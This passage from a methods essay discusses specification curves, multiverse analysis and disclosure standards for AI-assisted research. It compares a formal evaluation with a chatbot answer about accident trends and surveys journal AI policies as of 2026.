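Analysts can choose a set of specifications that makes a result look better, and requiring a specification curve would give them a reason to do so. This is harder when someone else chooses the specifications. *Introducing Synchronous Robustness Reports* proposes guidelines for journals to publish robustness reports with an article. Fa and Culjak suggest that publishers require a runnable package of data and code, and encourage reviewers to have an agent check the main claim. With such a package, the newspaper could add the missing baselines itself.

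Gao and Xiao warn that if readers and referees expect every result to survive every check, authors may report only the checks that pass. Suppose a real effect has an 80% chance of being significant in each of ten specifications. If the chances were independent, it would be significant in all ten only 11% of the time. Real specifications overlap, so the figure would be higher, but many honest authors would still fail. Penalising them would reward anyone who quietly dropped two or three results. Gao and Xiao recommend transparency and realistic expectations of how often a sound result should hold. A requirement could follow this advice by making analysts publish their results without setting a pass mark.

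Compulsory specification curves could also exaggerate doubt. An agent told to produce 200 specifications will produce that many, even if some control for the wrong variable or answer a different question. Del Giudice and Gangestad's distinction between equivalent and non-equivalent options applies to AI agents as much as to human analysts. A rule should therefore require a stated estimand and a reason for each option, and should not set a minimum number of specifications. Judgement would still be needed because, as Bertran and colleagues concede, what counts as reasonable depends on the standards someone chooses. They also expect AI auditors to do much of the checking, since people could not review so many analyses, and how to evaluate those auditors is an open question.

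Finally, readers may mistake hundreds of analyses for proof, as Rohrer and colleagues have already warned about research done by humans. Bertran and colleagues' 3,303 approved analyses drew on three data sets, and running more analyses would not have added data. To prevent this misreading, a summary could begin with the range of results and the analytic choice that affects them most, and give the number of specifications in an appendix.

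### A formal report and a chat answer

How much an analyst should disclose depends on what people will do with the result. One journal's policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, already calls for detail in proportion to a result's importance and novelty. Major results need full scripts, prompts and the model version, while trivial ones may need little or no explanation.

Suppose the mayor's office publishes a formal evaluation of the law, and a resident asks a chatbot whether accidents have fallen since the law took effect. The table suggests what the evaluation and the chatbot's answer should each contain.

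| | Formal evaluation | Chat answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The law's effect on the accident rate of all drivers in its first two years | The change from 2021 to 2022 for all drivers |
| Baseline | The one chosen, and the reason | The year 2021, which was unusually bad |
| Alternatives | Every reasonable option, with separate curves for young drivers and other estimands | The averages of the last three and five years |
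| Range | Falls of 4.4% to 17.5% | Falls of 7.3% to 20.0% |
| Search | Prompts, model, date and complete log | Whether it left out any conflicting results |
| Attempts to refute | Changes in years without a new law, and in cities without one | A warning that something other than the law may explain the fall |

In a chat, two sentences are enough: "Accidents fell 20% from 2021 to 2022, but 2021 was a bad year, and the fall was 11% compared with the average of the previous three years and 7% compared with the previous five. The records don't show whether the law was responsible." A full specification curve would be excessive here, since few people want to wait 15 minutes for an answer to a simple question. The two other baselines take almost no extra work, because they come from the table of accident rates that the chatbot already needed for the 20%.

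A resident who asks for the change between 2021 and 2022 has chosen the baseline herself, so one number is a complete answer. If the chatbot only found the 20% on the city's website, it can't calculate a range, but it should name the city as the source, give the years if the page does, and say that it has not checked the records. If somebody puts the chatbot's answer in a press release or a budget, whoever publishes the claim should have to meet the fuller standard.

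### What journals require now

A search of journal policies up to December 2026 found none that requires a multiverse analysis or a specification curve for AI-generated results. The search did not cover funders, preprint servers, AI developers or regulators, so one of them may have such a rule.

*TOP 2025* comes closest to a requirement. Institutions that adopt it can enable, encourage or require multiverse studies, but it describes itself as an adaptable framework, not a universal mandate. Mellor (2026), in *Announcing a New Resource for Journals and Publishers*, introduces the Center for Open Science's guidance on how journals can implement the guidelines. The guidance covers seven research practices, including sharing data, code and analysis plans, but not multiverse analysis. For each practice, a journal can ask authors to disclose, to share and cite, or to obtain certification. Replication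 Research's *About the Journal* lists multiverse analyses among the submissions the journal accepts, which is different from requiring one with every paper.

Journals' rules on AI mostly concern authorship and disclosure. Manusights' *Journal AI Policies in 2026* (2026), a commercial survey, checked 49 policies governing 100 journals in October 2026. It found that 45 rule out listing AI as an author and 44 require some form of disclosure. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* asks for a disclosure statement on submission and holds authors responsible for checking what AI tools produce. A reader told only that the city used an AI analyst would not know about the eleven other results.

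Bertran and colleagues' demand for prompts has made more progress. According to a secondary source, *R0031/2026-03-29/C008* (2026), the *Science* journals require authors to give the full prompt, the tool and its version in the methods section. Journal Metrics (2026) reports that authors following GAMER, a nine-item checklist for medical research that uses generative AI, should give the actual prompts or describe them clearly. Authors have to follow the checklist only if their journal adopts it.

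Some evidence suggests that journal rules work. Mellor cites research in which papers from journals with strong data- and code-sharing policies were easier to reproduce, though the policies may not fully explain the difference, since careful authors may prefer such journals. A rule about multiverse analysis would also be harder to enforce than one about sharing, because an editor can see whether a data file is missing but can't see whether a baseline was left out of the analysis.
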